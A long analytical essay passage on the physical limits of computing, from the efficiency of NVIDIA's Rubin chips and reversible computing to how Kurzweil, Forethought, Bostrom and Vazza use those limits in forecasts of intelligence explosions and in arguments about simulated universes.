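Rubin is a leading AI processor of 2026. NVIDIA lists a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of them at 1.4 × 10^21 4-bit operations per second for training, or 1.6 × 10^20 at 16 bits. That is 1.4 × 10^13 operations per joule at 4 bits and 1.6 × 10^12 at 16 bits. These are peak speeds, so real workloads achieve less. Each 4-bit operation uses about 25 million times the Landauer limit.

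Rubin's 16-bit value is lower than the 4.5 × 10^12 that earlier comparisons used for the B200, an older chip. The B200's peak speed assumes that half the numbers are zeros the chip can skip, while NVIDIA marks Rubin's training speeds as dense, meaning they don't count skipped zeros. The 2,500 watts per Rubin processor also include power for the rest of the site. AgentWiki lists 1,800 to 2,300 watts for the processor alone, which would raise Rubin's 16-bit efficiency to around 2 × 10^12.

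At 16 bits, Rubin is at most about 1.6 times as efficient as the H100. The historical trend in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) would have nearly quadrupled the H100's efficiency in four years. Manufacturers have achieved much of the recent gain by switching to shorter numbers, but they can't keep shortening them for long below 4 bits.

Speed per kilogram depends on what counts as part of the computer. Assuming one kilogram of hardware per processor, Rubin performs 3.5 × 10^16 4-bit operations per second per kilogram. Including each processor's share of the rack, with power supplies and cabling, would probably lower this by another factor of ten or more.

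### The case for reversible computing, and its costs

An ordinary chip charges a wire to represent a 1 and then discards the charge, so nearly all the energy becomes heat. A reversible chip raises the voltage gradually and draws the charge back into the power supply. Its loss per operation falls roughly in proportion to its speed. A circuit that runs half as fast loses half as much energy per operation and draws a quarter of the power, so four such circuits produce the same heat as one fast circuit and perform twice as many operations. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* uses the same rule to argue that slow reversible machines compute more overall than fast hot ones. No known law sets a minimum loss per operation for a reversible chip. The limit that Ho and colleagues calculated doesn't apply to such chips because it assumes that the charge is discarded.

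The main drawback of running circuits slowly to save energy is that the same work takes more of them. If four circuits do the work of two, each kilogram of hardware does half as much computing. To cut the energy per operation a thousandfold at the same total speed, an operator would need a thousand times as many circuits. Transistors also leak charge all the time, so slower operations lose more energy to leakage, and beyond some point slowing down further uses more energy than it saves.

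Memory is another difficulty for reversible computing. In Bennett's original method, the computer records its history so that it can undo each step, and the record grows with the length of the computation. Lloyd's ordinary-matter kilogram has 10^25 bits and performs 10^40 operations per second, so a complete history would fill its memory in 10^-15 seconds. Later methods keep less of the record and recompute the rest, which takes extra time. Nobody knows whether every computation can be made reversible without a growing overhead in either time or memory. A reversible program usually also has to keep its input, and Wolpert and colleagues point out that overwriting the old input with a new one again takes energy.

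A reversible computer also needs energy to drive it forward. Without any, it would wander randomly backwards and forwards, and a program of 10^12 steps would take around 10^24 steps to finish. Losing a little energy at each step keeps it moving forward, but the total loss then normally grows with the length of the program. Correcting errors uses more energy because it involves erasing bits.

Markov was sceptical for more practical reasons. Wires and the gates that boost their signals used 30–60% of a conventional chip's energy, and making the logic reversible would not remove that loss. Superconducting circuits at 4 kelvin had already worked below the Landauer limit, but he thought they failed to scale up. He also argued that the uncertainty principle forbids computing with zero energy, but here he confused the energy a machine must contain with the heat it must release.

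Reversible hardware has advanced only a little since then. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* traces the idea back to the 1960s and mentions test systems that the engineer Michael Frank worked on at MIT in the 1990s. The latest example is Ice River, a chip from the London startup Vaire that includes its own energy-recycling power supply. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives energy-recovery factors of 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for a circuit that adds numbers. If the factor is an ordinary circuit's energy use divided by the reversible circuit's, the adder saves 29%, which is consistent with the saving of about 30% that TechRadar reports from a test in August 2025.

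Vaire had earlier told Kahn (2025), a reporter at *Fortune*, that the technology could halve the electricity used for many computations, which nobody had independently verified at the time. Its chief technology officer, Hannah Earley, told eeNews Europe that the team had kept the logic "relatively simple and unoptimized" and would concentrate on it in a second chip. On its website, Vaire projects that all computation will be reversible in 15 years. The company has a product to sell, and its evidence so far is a saving of about 0.15 orders of magnitude on a simple circuit.

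### How far apart the levels are

The table lists the results for one kilogram of hardware. The last three rows assume that each kilogram gets 2,500 watts, as each Rubin processor does.

| One kilogram as | Operations per second | Operations per joule of heat | What counts as an operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyd's ultimate laptop | 5.4 × 10^50 | 1.3 × 10^24, at the highest error rate it can tolerate | Change of state |
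| Ordinary matter, fully reversible | 10^40 | No known limit | Change of state |
| Ideal computer that erases a bit at every step, 300 K | 9 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^20 | Erasure |
| Conventional chip at the limit of Ho and colleagues | 1.2 × 10^19 | 4.7 × 10^15 | 4-bit arithmetic |
| Rubin, 2026 | 3.5 × 10^16 | 1.4 × 10^13 | 4-bit arithmetic |

The limit for ordinary matter is 10.7 orders of magnitude below the ultimate laptop's. Engineering cannot close this gap for anything made of atoms, because faster switching would break chemical bonds.

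The next gap, 16.1 orders of magnitude, is the largest and is due entirely to heat. Its size depends on the Landauer limit, which is a law of physics, and on two engineering matters, the 2,500 watts and the decision to erase at every step. A forecast that puts future computers near 10^40 therefore depends on almost perfect reversible computing at enormous speed, even though reversible circuits save energy by running slowly.

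Another 4.9 orders of magnitude separate the ideal eraser from the best conventional chip. Nearly two of them come from protection against thermal noise, which is physically unavoidable for any switch that discards its energy. About two and a half come from changing the unit to 4-bit operations, each of which takes tens to thousands of switches. Wires account for most of the rest, and better materials or layouts could recover part of that.

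The last gap, between Rubin and the estimated limit of its technology, is 2.5 orders of magnitude and is due entirely to engineering. It is the only gap that chipmakers can narrow by improving the kind of chip they already build.

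## Forecasts of superintelligence that cite the limits

Writers who expect superintelligent machines often cite the gap between Lloyd's limit and current hardware as evidence that computers can keep improving for a long time. Some claim only that physics leaves room for improvement, but others expect computers to reach the limit, which requires evidence that Lloyd didn't offer.

### Early reactions to Lloyd's paper

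*Nature* published the paper on 31 August 2000. Four days later, John Clark (2000) posted its last three sentences, without comment, to the extropians mailing list, for people who hoped that technology would transform human life. The excerpt included the remark about 250 years of Moore's law, but also the qualifying clause "as seems highly unlikely" and Lloyd's statement that computing under such extreme conditions may not be possible.

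A press report by George Johnson (2000), carried by the newsletter HPCwire, was also careful. Johnson gave Lloyd's speed limit and explained that such work is "not about what is probable but what is possible". He thought it unlikely that Apple or IBM would ever sell anything like the ultimate laptop, repeated Lloyd's doubts about packaging, stability and control, and left out Lloyd's figure of 250 years. His one mistake was to call the limit "an ideal to aim for", because engineers cannot tell from a limit which direction to take.

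Some later writers dropped the qualification. *The Future of Scientific Simulations* (2008) discusses the exponential growth of processing speed and memory. Citing Lloyd, it concludes that, apart from theorems about what no computer can calculate, "the only limit to this trend is the physical limit of matter" or of the universe. This treats an upper bound as a forecast, because it implies that nothing else will stop the growth first, whereas Lloyd expected Moore's law to break down at some point.

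### Kurzweil's thousand-dollar computer of 2080

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), went furthest in turning Lloyd's figure into a forecast. He divided it by 10^16 calculations per second for each human brain and by ten billion people, and concluded that a one-kilogram computer at the limit would match five trillion trillion human civilisations. He then conceded that a technology reaching the limit is hard to imagine, and used a lower figure of 10^42 calculations per second for a cool, reversible computer. That much computing, he wrote, is "estimated to be available for one thousand dollars by 2080". He expected progress to continue after that and to get "very close to the ultimate limits".

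The last two statements are projections. Kurzweil kept Lloyd's caveat about packaging but omitted from this passage the one about Moore's law, which is what matters for predicting a date.

Kurzweil had no design behind his figure of 10^42, which he got by multiplying 10^27 bits by 10^15 changes of state per bit per second. Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter uses the same rate but one bit per atom, whereas Kurzweil used 100. Kurzweil cited a University of Oklahoma experiment in which researchers stored 1,024 bits using a molecule with 19 hydrogen atoms, and took it to show that an atom can hold at least 50 bits. But the spin of a hydrogen nucleus has only two fully distinguishable states, so 19 nuclei can hold at most 19 bits. The researchers read the 1,024 bits from the combined signal of a vast number of identical molecules. At one bit per atom, Kurzweil's total falls to Lloyd's 10^40.

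Heat is a bigger problem. Kurzweil claimed that a one-kilogram computer could perform 10^42 operations per second "without producing significant heat". But a few pages earlier he acknowledged that correcting an error takes energy, and gave one error in 10^10 operations as an example. At that rate, the machine would have to erase 10^32 bits per second. At 300 kelvin, this would produce 3 × 10^11 watts of heat, about the output of 300 large nuclear reactors, from an object the size of a laptop.

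Kurzweil took the date of 2080 from a chart of past growth in computing per dollar. His text gives three points on the curve:

| Date | Calculations per second for $1,000 |
|---|---|
| Early 2030s | 10^17 |
| Mid-2040s | 10^26 |
| 2080 | 10^42 |

To get from the first point to the second, computing per dollar would have to double every five or six months. From the mid-2040s to 2080, the doubling would slow to every eight months, although Kurzweil argues that technological progress speeds up over time. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he gave a single rate that is easier to test. He said computation per dollar had grown a billionfold since he was a student and would do so again in the next 25 years, which means doubling every ten months.

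Two graphics cards provide a rough test of Kurzweil's forecast. NVIDIA launched the GeForce 8800 GTX in 2006 at $599, with a peak speed of 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. In January 2025 it launched the GeForce RTX 5080 at $999, with 5.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s at the same 32-bit precision. Speed per dollar rose about 100-fold in 18 years, doubling every 2.8 years. Counting the newer card's 1.8 × 10^15 operations per second on 4-bit numbers instead raises the improvement to about 3,000-fold and shortens the doubling time to 19 months. Doubling every ten months would have produced a more than three-million-fold improvement. Adjusting for inflation would increase the measured improvements by a factor of less than two.

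$1,000 would buy 10^42 calculations per second in about 2280 if the slower of the two measured rates continued, and in about 2165 if the faster one did. The gap between these dates shows how much a projection over 25 or more orders of magnitude depends on the growth rate. Neither date is a forecast, because conventional chips can become only a few hundred times more efficient.

Kurzweil's figures for total production also look too high. He expected the world to spend a trillion dollars a year on computation by 2030. At 10^17 calculations per second for each $1,000, that would buy at least 10^26 calculations per second of new capacity each year in the early 2030s. Shiller's figure for a year's production of AI chips is 10^22 FLOP/s. Other kinds of chip would add to that, but production would still have to grow roughly 10,000-fold in about six years to reach Kurzweil's level on time.

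Kurzweil's better-known date, 2045 for the Singularity, does not depend on Lloyd's work. In a reconstruction of the argument by AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI, $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second by the mid-2040s, so a trillion dollars would buy 10^35. Kurzweil put the capacity of all living human brains at 10^26 and concluded that each year's new machines would be a billion times more powerful than all those brains combined. AI Impacts notes that this combines an extrapolation of hardware trends with a guess about how much computing it would take to transform society.

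In Kurzweil's book, Lloyd's ceiling answers only the objection that physics will soon stop the trend. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near*, on the forum LessWrong, argues that he cherry-picked technologies that grew exponentially and ignored the many that did not. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Singularity Is Far*, describes Kurzweil as expecting trends to continue almost unabated until they reach fundamental physical limits. Aaronson is less hopeful because he thinks human malice and stupidity could end civilisation first.

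Kurzweil's reason for expecting progress all the way to the limit was that future machines would be intelligent enough to find a way. He conceded that computing with subatomic particles was speculative, but thought that if it is possible, later intelligences are "likely to figure out the necessary processes". A projection needs this further premise, which assumes that enough intelligence can achieve whatever physics allows, however much material, energy and experimentation that takes. Lloyd's calculation provides no evidence for it.

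Summaries can omit even Kurzweil's own timetable. Fourmilab's *Books by Kurzweil, Ray*, a page of book reviews, describes an almost instantaneous take-off in which computers start designing their successors and are soon "rapidly converging on the ultimate physical limits". In the book, the thousand-dollar machine of 2080 comes 35 years after the Singularity and would still be more than eight orders of magnitude below Lloyd's limit.

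### When Moore's law must have ended

A limit on computation can support a claim that growth must stop by a certain date. Krauss and Starkman made such a claim about Moore's law in *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004). They calculated how much information a civilisation could process in the entire future of the universe.

Krauss and Starkman start from the accelerating expansion of space. Galaxies beyond a distance of *c*/*H*, where *H* is the expansion rate, recede faster than light and are out of reach. If a civilisation sent out machines to turn distant matter into radiation and beam it home, it could collect energy only from within half that distance, because radiation from further away would never arrive. The expansion would also weaken the radiation that did arrive. They put the total energy collected at about 3.5 × 10^67 joules.

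The expansion also sets a minimum temperature, because every observer in such a universe receives faint radiation at about 3 × 10^-30 kelvin, and keeping a computer colder than that takes a constant supply of energy. Erasing one bit at this temperature releases at least 2.6 × 10^-53 joules. Dividing the available energy by this amount gives 1.35 × 10^120 bits. Krauss and Starkman also considered leaving the computers next to their fuel and sending only the results home, which gave about a sixth as many bits because each computer eventually loses contact.

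Krauss and Starkman's "Universal Limits on Computation" concludes that Moore's law "cannot continue unabated for more than 600 years". The paper does not show the calculation, but it seems to start from a single bit, which would take about 399 doublings to reach the limit of 1.35 × 10^120 bits, or 599 years at 18 months each. Starting instead from a computer of 2000 that performs 10^10 operations per second, and counting everything it and its successors process, gives a little over 500 years. The 600-year figure is therefore generous, which is appropriate for an upper limit.

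Krauss and Starkman concluded that Moore's law can't last more than 600 years, which is no reason to expect it to last that long, or even ten years. Their conclusion also relies on the Landauer limit, which reversible computers could in principle avoid. *The Future of Scientific Simulations* cites them alongside Lloyd as if they had shown where growth will stop, although they had shown only a limit that it can't exceed.

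### How far an intelligence explosion could go

More recent work examines how much AI could improve before it meets physical limits. The main example is Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill. An *intelligence explosion* is a period of very rapid progress in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design still better ones. The paper distinguishes three ways AI could drive its own progress: writing better software, designing better chips, and running the factories that make them.

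The paper measures progress in *effective compute*, which counts software improvements as if they were extra hardware. If a new algorithm needs half as much computing for the same result, effective compute doubles. These are the estimates of how much room is left:

| Source of improvement | Orders of magnitude | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 12 | Comparison with human learning |
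| Chip technology | About 6, of which 2 with present technology | Landauer limit |
| Chip production on Earth | About 5 | Electricity use and sunlight |
| Chip production in space | A further 9 | Total output of the Sun |

Better software alone could therefore raise effective compute by 12 orders of magnitude. Adding chip technology could bring the total to 18, adding factories on Earth to 23, and capturing all the Sun's energy to 32.

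A companion note, Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), explains the numbers. It assumes that a human learns over a lifetime with about 10^24 floating-point operations, and estimates that training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would take 10^29. If an operation is as useful in a computer as in a brain, software could improve by at least five orders of magnitude. The note allows four to ten more because brains learn from limited data and evolution did not optimise them for learning. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

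More than half of the 23 orders of magnitude come from a judgement about algorithms rather than a physical limit like Lloyd's, since no known law limits how efficiently a machine can learn. The starting point of 10^24 operations is also uncertain. It assumes a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s for about 30 years, and Carlsmith's range for the brain's computing speed moves the estimate by two orders of magnitude in either direction.

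The estimate for chip technology comes closer to a ceiling. The Landauer limit allows about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule at room temperature. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and puts out 8, so it must erase about 8 bits, which the note rounds up to 10 to cover intermediate steps. That gives 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, 6.5 orders of magnitude more than the 10^13 of current chips.

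Forethought offers this as a limit for irreversible computers, but ten erasures is far too few for them. An ordinary circuit discards the output of each gate, and multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes 64 AND gates before any adding starts. Losing only ten bits would require nearly all the intermediate steps to be reversible. The margin against thermal noise removes nearly two more orders of magnitude. The two orders of magnitude for present technology come from the study by Ho and colleagues and are better supported than the other four.

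For chip production, the note estimates that AI uses 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity, and that this share could grow a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase the economy's energy supply by a factor of about 3,000. Together, these give a factor of 300,000, or a little over five orders of magnitude. Collecting all the Sun's light would add another factor of a billion. Physicists know the Sun's output well, so this part of the estimate is a sound upper limit for the solar system.

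Forethought states its uncertainty openly, but more fully in some places than in others. It describes the companion note as rough and warns there that progress could slow long before the limits because of diminishing returns, regulation or other factors. In the main paper, that warning is in a footnote, and the tables are labelled "Numbers are very rough!" The abstract in Forethought's newsletter describes effective compute as "potentially increasing by 20-30 orders of magnitude before hitting physical limits", without the warning.

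On their own, these numbers measure the room for growth. The paper also estimates how likely progress is to accelerate once AI does the work, ignoring human obstacles such as regulation. The estimate is about 50% for software alone, 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% when AI also runs the factories.

### Whether growth would reach the limits

Physics does not stop machines at the human level, though the strong support for this claim comes from designs and existing machines rather than from Lloyd's ceiling. If the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, matching it at the efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated for the best conventional chips would take about 3.4 watts, compared with the brain's 20. By the same measure, the 100-megawatt data centre of Rubin processors that NVIDIA describes already has the peak speed of 160,000 brains. These comparisons cover only computing power,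 and how well such a machine would think depends on its software.

The forum post *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* argues that limits will take hold at about the human level of knowledge, give or take an order of magnitude, because Moore's law is slowing down. But people can still make more chips even if each chip improves more slowly, and no known physical limit lies near the computing power of one brain. The post does identify the right question, which is where the limits start to matter. Its author concedes that it would be "a bit too late for us" if they mattered only once AI had used up the resources of the universe.

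Computing power may stop growing before it reaches the physical limits, because physics permits many things that nobody will build and growth usually stops for other reasons. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad gives the example of world population. A well-known 1960 model closely fitted past growth with a hyperbola, a curve that becomes infinite at a fixed date, and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed long before the population reached physical limits such as the supply of sunlight, mainly because people chose to have fewer children. Demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

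Defenders of the intelligence explosion can reasonably reply that even distant limits matter when growth is fast enough, because the time needed to reach a limit depends on the logarithm of the distance. Forethought estimates that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, an increase of 23 orders of magnitude would take 23 years. Forethought also considers a theoretical maximum speed of one doubling a day, partly because fruit flies, and therefore their brains, can double in number in about that time. The same increase would then take 76 days. Progress becomes infinite in simplified models of an intelligence explosion, so anyone using them needs a physical limit to know where progress stops. Higher limits also leave more time for progress to accelerate, which raises its top speed.

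This reply is sound, but it assumes that rapid growth continues, and the physical limits provide no evidence for that. Thorstad's objection is aimed at this assumption. He does not claim that an intelligence explosion is physically impossible. His complaint is that its defenders need strong evidence that growth will stay fast over many orders of magnitude, and that showing such growth to be physically possible is not enough. He gives several reasons to expect it to slow:

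- *Ideas become harder to find.* Drug companies got more than forty approved drugs for each billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, and less than one in the 2000s.
- *One slow step delays the whole process.* If nine-tenths of a task can run arbitrarily fast and the rest cannot speed up, the task as a whole can become at most ten times faster. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, which take time to build.
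- *Practical constraints appear early.* Chips overheat, new factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are already only about ten atoms across.
- *More computing brings less than proportional gains.* The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

Thorstad supports the last point with a study of games, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential growth in computing brought only linear gains in performance. The evidence from games is weaker than it looks, because chess ratings are logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds.

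Thorstad and Forethought largely agree about how hard new ideas have been to find in the past. Thorstad reports that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014 while Moore's law continued, so the industry increased its research effort about eighteen-fold, or by 4.2 doublings. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. Each doubling of research effort therefore came with about five doublings of transistor count, and Forethought gives the same figure for chip performance per dollar.

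Thorstad takes this history as a warning because each improvement required more effort than the last, while Forethought takes it as grounds for expecting acceleration. If computing power can run AI researchers, then more computing power means more research effort, and progress accelerates as long as each doubling of effort yields more than one doubling of output. The historical figure of five is well above one, although Forethought expects a lower number when only intellectual work increases, and a still lower one as chips approach their limits. For software, it estimates only 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

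The disagreement is therefore about whether more computing amounts to more research effort. Thorstad's points about slow steps and less than proportional gains both suggest that it only partly does. The history of chips can't settle the question, because human researchers did the work. Forethought does not assume that progress will reach the limits. In one of the three scenarios it finds fairly plausible, rapid progress in software slows after about three orders of magnitude, nine short of the estimated limit.

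## The simulation argument

An argument can use an enormous figure for computing power without forecasting that anyone will reach it. The best-known example is Nick Bostrom's "Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?" (2003), which needs only a lower bound on what an advanced civilisation could compute. Bostrom quoted Lloyd's upper limit for one kilogram of matter but used a more conservative figure of 10^42 operations per second, because it relied only on designs that engineers already understood.

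### Three alternatives

Bostrom argued that at least one of these statements is true:

1. Almost no civilisations at our level survive to become "posthuman", which means acquiring most of the technology that physical laws and available resources permit.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations run a significant number of *ancestor simulations*, which are simulations of people like their own forebears.
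3. We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

Let *p* be the fraction of civilisations at our level that become posthuman, *i* the fraction of those that run many ancestor simulations, and *N* the average number that each of them runs. If a simulation contains about as many people as a real history, the fraction of people with experiences like ours who are simulated is

*piN* / (*piN* + 1).

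If *N* is 10^10 and *p* and *i* are each only 1%, *piN* is a million, and all but one in a million such people are simulated. With *N* that large, the fraction who are simulated is close to 1 unless *p* or *i* is tiny, which gives the three alternatives. Computing power matters to the argument only because it allows *N* to be large. Bostrom also assumed that a suitable computer program would be conscious, and that if people cannot tell whether they are simulated, their confidence that they are should equal this fraction.

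### The cost of simulating human history

Bostrom assumed 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second for each human brain. He multiplied this by 100 billion people, 50 years of life each and 30 million seconds per year, and reported a total of 10^33 to 10^36 operations for all human mental history. The product of these inputs is 1.5 × 10^34 to 1.5 × 10^37, about 15 times his total.

The slip makes little difference, because a computer running at 10^42 operations per second could perform 10^36 operations in a millionth of a second and 1.5 × 10^37 in 15 millionths. Even if each history took the larger number of operations, the computer could simulate about 67,000 complete histories every second.

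These totals cover only brains. Bostrom thought simulating everything else would take little extra computation, because the senses deliver only about 10^8 bits per second and the simulators would have to include only what people might notice. He wrote that "the microscopic structure of the inside of the Earth can be safely omitted" and that the computer could fill in other fine detail when somebody looked.

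His description of the machine is less reliable. He called it a computer with the mass of a large planet, and *Why Make a Matrix?*, a popular version of the argument, calls it a "planetary-sized computer". But the 10^42 figure comes from Bradbury's star-powered matrioshka brain, which would give off about 10^26 watts at Drexler's efficiency. To radiate that much heat, a ball the size of Jupiter would need a surface temperature of about 13,000 kelvin, more than twice the Sun's. At 300 kelvin, it could radiate only 2.8 × 10^19 watts, enough for about 3 × 10^35 instructions per second.

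### How much could go wrong with the estimate

Suppose a civilisation runs one machine at 10^42 operations per second for a million years and uses 1% of that time for ancestor simulations. It could simulate 2 × 10^16 histories, using the higher estimate of the brain's computing power. If the argument requires a hundred simulated histories for each real one, that number could be 14 orders of magnitude too high and the premise would still hold.

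The table gives the time needed to simulate all human mental history once, for three machines and three estimates of the computation needed per brain. The middle estimate, 10^21, is Carlsmith's cautious upper value for matching the brain's performance, and the highest, 10^30, is the top of the range for emulation. The two planet-sized machines are limited by the heat they can radiate at 300 kelvin, and the calculation ignores the difficulty of getting that heat to the surface.

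| Machine | Operations per second | 10^17 per brain | 10^21 per brain | 10^30 per brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradbury's star-powered computer | 10^42 | 15 microseconds | 0.15 seconds | 5 years |
| Jupiter-sized, Drexler's efficiency | 3 × 10^35 | 1 minute | 6 days | 17 million years |
| Jupiter-sized, efficiency of a 2026 Rubin chip | 4.5 × 10^31 | 4 days | 100 years | 100 billion years |

The premise therefore doesn't depend on Drexler's untested machine. It fails only if a planet-sized computer has to simulate brains at close to the most computationally demanding level of detail. Somebody would still have to build that computer, or run smaller ones for much longer.

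Bostrom's paper assumes, without defending the point at length, that computation can produce conscious experience by itself. *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), a paper on Google DeepMind's website, argues that it cannot, because computation is a description that a conscious observer applies to a physical process. If that is right, a simulated history would contain no people, however many operations the computer could perform.

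### From what a civilisation could do to what it does

A large margin means that a civilisation could run many simulations, but *N* is the number it actually runs. A civilisation with room for 10^16 histories might run three. Bostrom's second alternative covers that case, as well as civilisations that run none. He suggested that posthumans might ban ancestor simulations because of the suffering in them, or lose interest. The first alternative covers civilisations that never build the machine. A reader who is sure that nobody will ever use computers this way can therefore accept the argument and choose one of the first two alternatives.

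Bostrom himself makes no forecast. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025), he assigns a "substantial probability" to the idea that we are simulated but declines to give a number. He also says that there is no very strong evidence for or against any of the three alternatives.

Some retellings omit this caution. A 2009 article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) says Bostrom believes that enormous computing power *will* be available, and cites Moore's law in support. It also lists Drexler's and Bradbury's figures among attempts to find an upper bound, although Bostrom used both as lower bounds. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz deliberately simplifies the argument, starting from the premise that we are likely to create lots of simulated beings. That premise is a projection, and it assumes that Bostrom's first two alternatives are false.

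The premises the argument needs also depend on how it defines an advanced civilisation. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, defines one as a civilisation capable of running an ancestor simulation. If such simulations were infeasible, no civilisation would count as advanced, and the first alternative would be true by definition, whether or not civilisations go extinct. Bostrom's definition refers to technology in general, so his argument needs a separate premise about computing.

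### Vazza's case that simulation is impossible

In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, the astrophysicist Franco Vazza (2025) used physical limits to argue that no universe like ours could contain a simulation of ours. For each of three cases, he used Bekenstein's limit to calculate the most information a region could contain given its size and energy. He then multiplied the number of bits by the Landauer limit at 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of the radiation that fills space today.

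| What is simulated | Smallest detail (m) | Information (bits) | Energy to write it once (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible universe | 1.6 × 10^-35 | 3.5 × 10^124 | 8.9 × 10^101 |
| Earth, full resolution | 1.6 × 10^-35 | 9.8 × 10^74 | 2.6 × 10^52 |
| Earth, low resolution | 1.2 × 10^-23 | 1.65 × 10^51 | 4.3 × 10^28 |

The smallest detail in the first two cases is the Planck length, the scale at which physicists expect present theories of space to break down. Recording the universe at that resolution would take 3 × 10^30 times the energy the universe contains. Recording the Earth at the same resolution would take the mass-energy of about 140,000 Suns, and Vazza assumed that the computer must use roughly that much energy again at every time step.

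Vazza based the low-resolution case on neutrinos, particles that pass through the whole planet almost undisturbed. Detectors have recorded some with energies of around 10^17 electronvolts, which corresponds to a wavelength of 1.2 × 10^-23 metres. He took this wavelength as the largest cell size for a grid that would agree with observation. Writing the data once would then need only about two minutes of the Sun's output, so he next considered how fast the computer would have to run. Light crosses one cell of the grid in 4 × 10^-32 seconds, and he required the computer to update every bit that often.

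Vazza chose as the computer the smallest black hole that could hold the data, with about the mass of a mid-sized asteroid. Applying Lloyd's limits, he found that the black hole would need either 4.2 × 10^13 or 3 × 10^15 seconds to simulate one second, depending on its temperature. These times equal 1.3 million and 95 million years, though Vazza prints the first as 14 million. Running the simulation in real time would take at least 10^66 watts, equivalent to converting the mass of 6 × 10^18 Suns into energy every second.

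The first two conclusions are well supported. Storing every detail of the visible universe would take all the information capacity of a universe like it. Simulating the Earth at full resolution, with each bit updated once per Planck time (the time light takes to cross a Planck length), would require about 2 × 10^118 operations per simulated second. At Lloyd's ceiling, a computer that did this in real time would need ten trillion times the mass of the visible universe.

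The third conclusion is weaker because it depends on the choice of computer and on how it handles heat. The low-resolution Earth needs about 4 × 10^82 operations per simulated second. Under Lloyd's ceiling, a computer with the mass of about 37 Suns could run it in real time. The ceiling therefore doesn't rule out such a machine, though it doesn't show that anyone could build one. Vazza also calculates power as if every operation used the Landauer limit, the minimum energy for erasing a bit, although Lloyd's black-hole computer erases nothing as it runs. Vazza mentions reversible computing in a footnote and replies that some erasure is unavoidable. That is true, but it doesn't justify assuming that every operation erases a bit.

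The result is also very sensitive to the time step. Vazza considered a step of 10^-20 seconds, about the shortest interval measured in a laboratory. The same black hole would then take between 40 and 10,000 seconds to simulate one second, and the power would fall by nearly 30 orders of magnitude, to between 10^37 and 10^40 watts. The upper value is comparable to the output of the brightest quasars. Vazza still judged that a microscopic black hole could not be supplied with this much power. He also objected that the simulation would run slower than real time, but the people inside would have no way to notice.

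### Whether a simulation has to include everything

Bekenstein's limit gives the most information that the Earth could contain. Vazza treats it as the least that a simulation would need, but an upper limit cannot establish a minimum. The Earth has only about 10^50 atoms, 25 orders of magnitude fewer than the number of bits in his full-resolution case. Vazza concedes that fewer bits might be enough, and cites his own earlier finding that about 4 × 10^16 bits can describe how the large-scale structure of the universe evolves. But he thinks it implausible that a faithful simulation could use several orders of magnitude fewer bits than the limit.

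Bostrom replies in the FAQ that Vazza has missed the point, since a simulation has to convince only the people in it. Computer games already draw only what a player can see. Simulators could read a simulated person's brain to predict where she will look next, and if she noticed a mistake, they could edit her memory or restart the simulation from an earlier point. Even if complete simulations were possible, the same computer could run simplified ones in far greater numbers, so a simulated person would probably be in one of those.

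Edge and Brown (2026) made a similar case in *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, a commentary in the journal that published Vazza's paper. Vazza had accepted that physics puts no obvious limit on simulating a single person's experience, but argued that once many people share a world and do experiments in it, the simulation "quickly escalates" into a detailed model of the planet. Edge and Brown objected that he asserts this without showing it, and that a shared world needs to be consistent only where somebody checks. Vazza (2026) replied on Mastodon that the two sides could forever accuse each other of missing the point, and that he stood by his view.

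Edge and Brown are right that Vazza did not calculate the escalation, but nobody has calculated how much computation the less demanding kind of simulation would need either. Some experiments are hard to fake. If a simulated quantum computer finds the factors of a huge number, anyone can multiply them to check, so the simulators must either find the real factors or tamper with the people checking. Bostrom allowed for such exceptions in 2003, and says in the FAQ that simulators could use quantum computers themselves.

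Ordinary computers inside the simulation would also have to give correct answers. At present this would add little to the computation required, since eight billion brains at Bostrom's rates need 8 × 10^23 to 8 × 10^26 operations per second, far more than the 10^22 FLOP/s of a year's AI chips. If Shiller's highest projection for 2050 came true, simulating the chips would take more computation than simulating the people. Bostrom suggests that simulators might end a simulation when its inhabitants start using too much computing power.

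The simulators' physics may also differ from ours. Vazza tested this by generating a million imaginary universes, varying six physical constants over 20 orders of magnitude each. He found many combinations that would allow a low-resolution Earth to run in real time on the equivalent of about one gigawatt. He thought nobody could test the idea for universes with entirely different laws. Scott Aaronson's *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation* similarly advises critics of the hypothesis to "blame it for being unfalsifiable rather than for being falsified".

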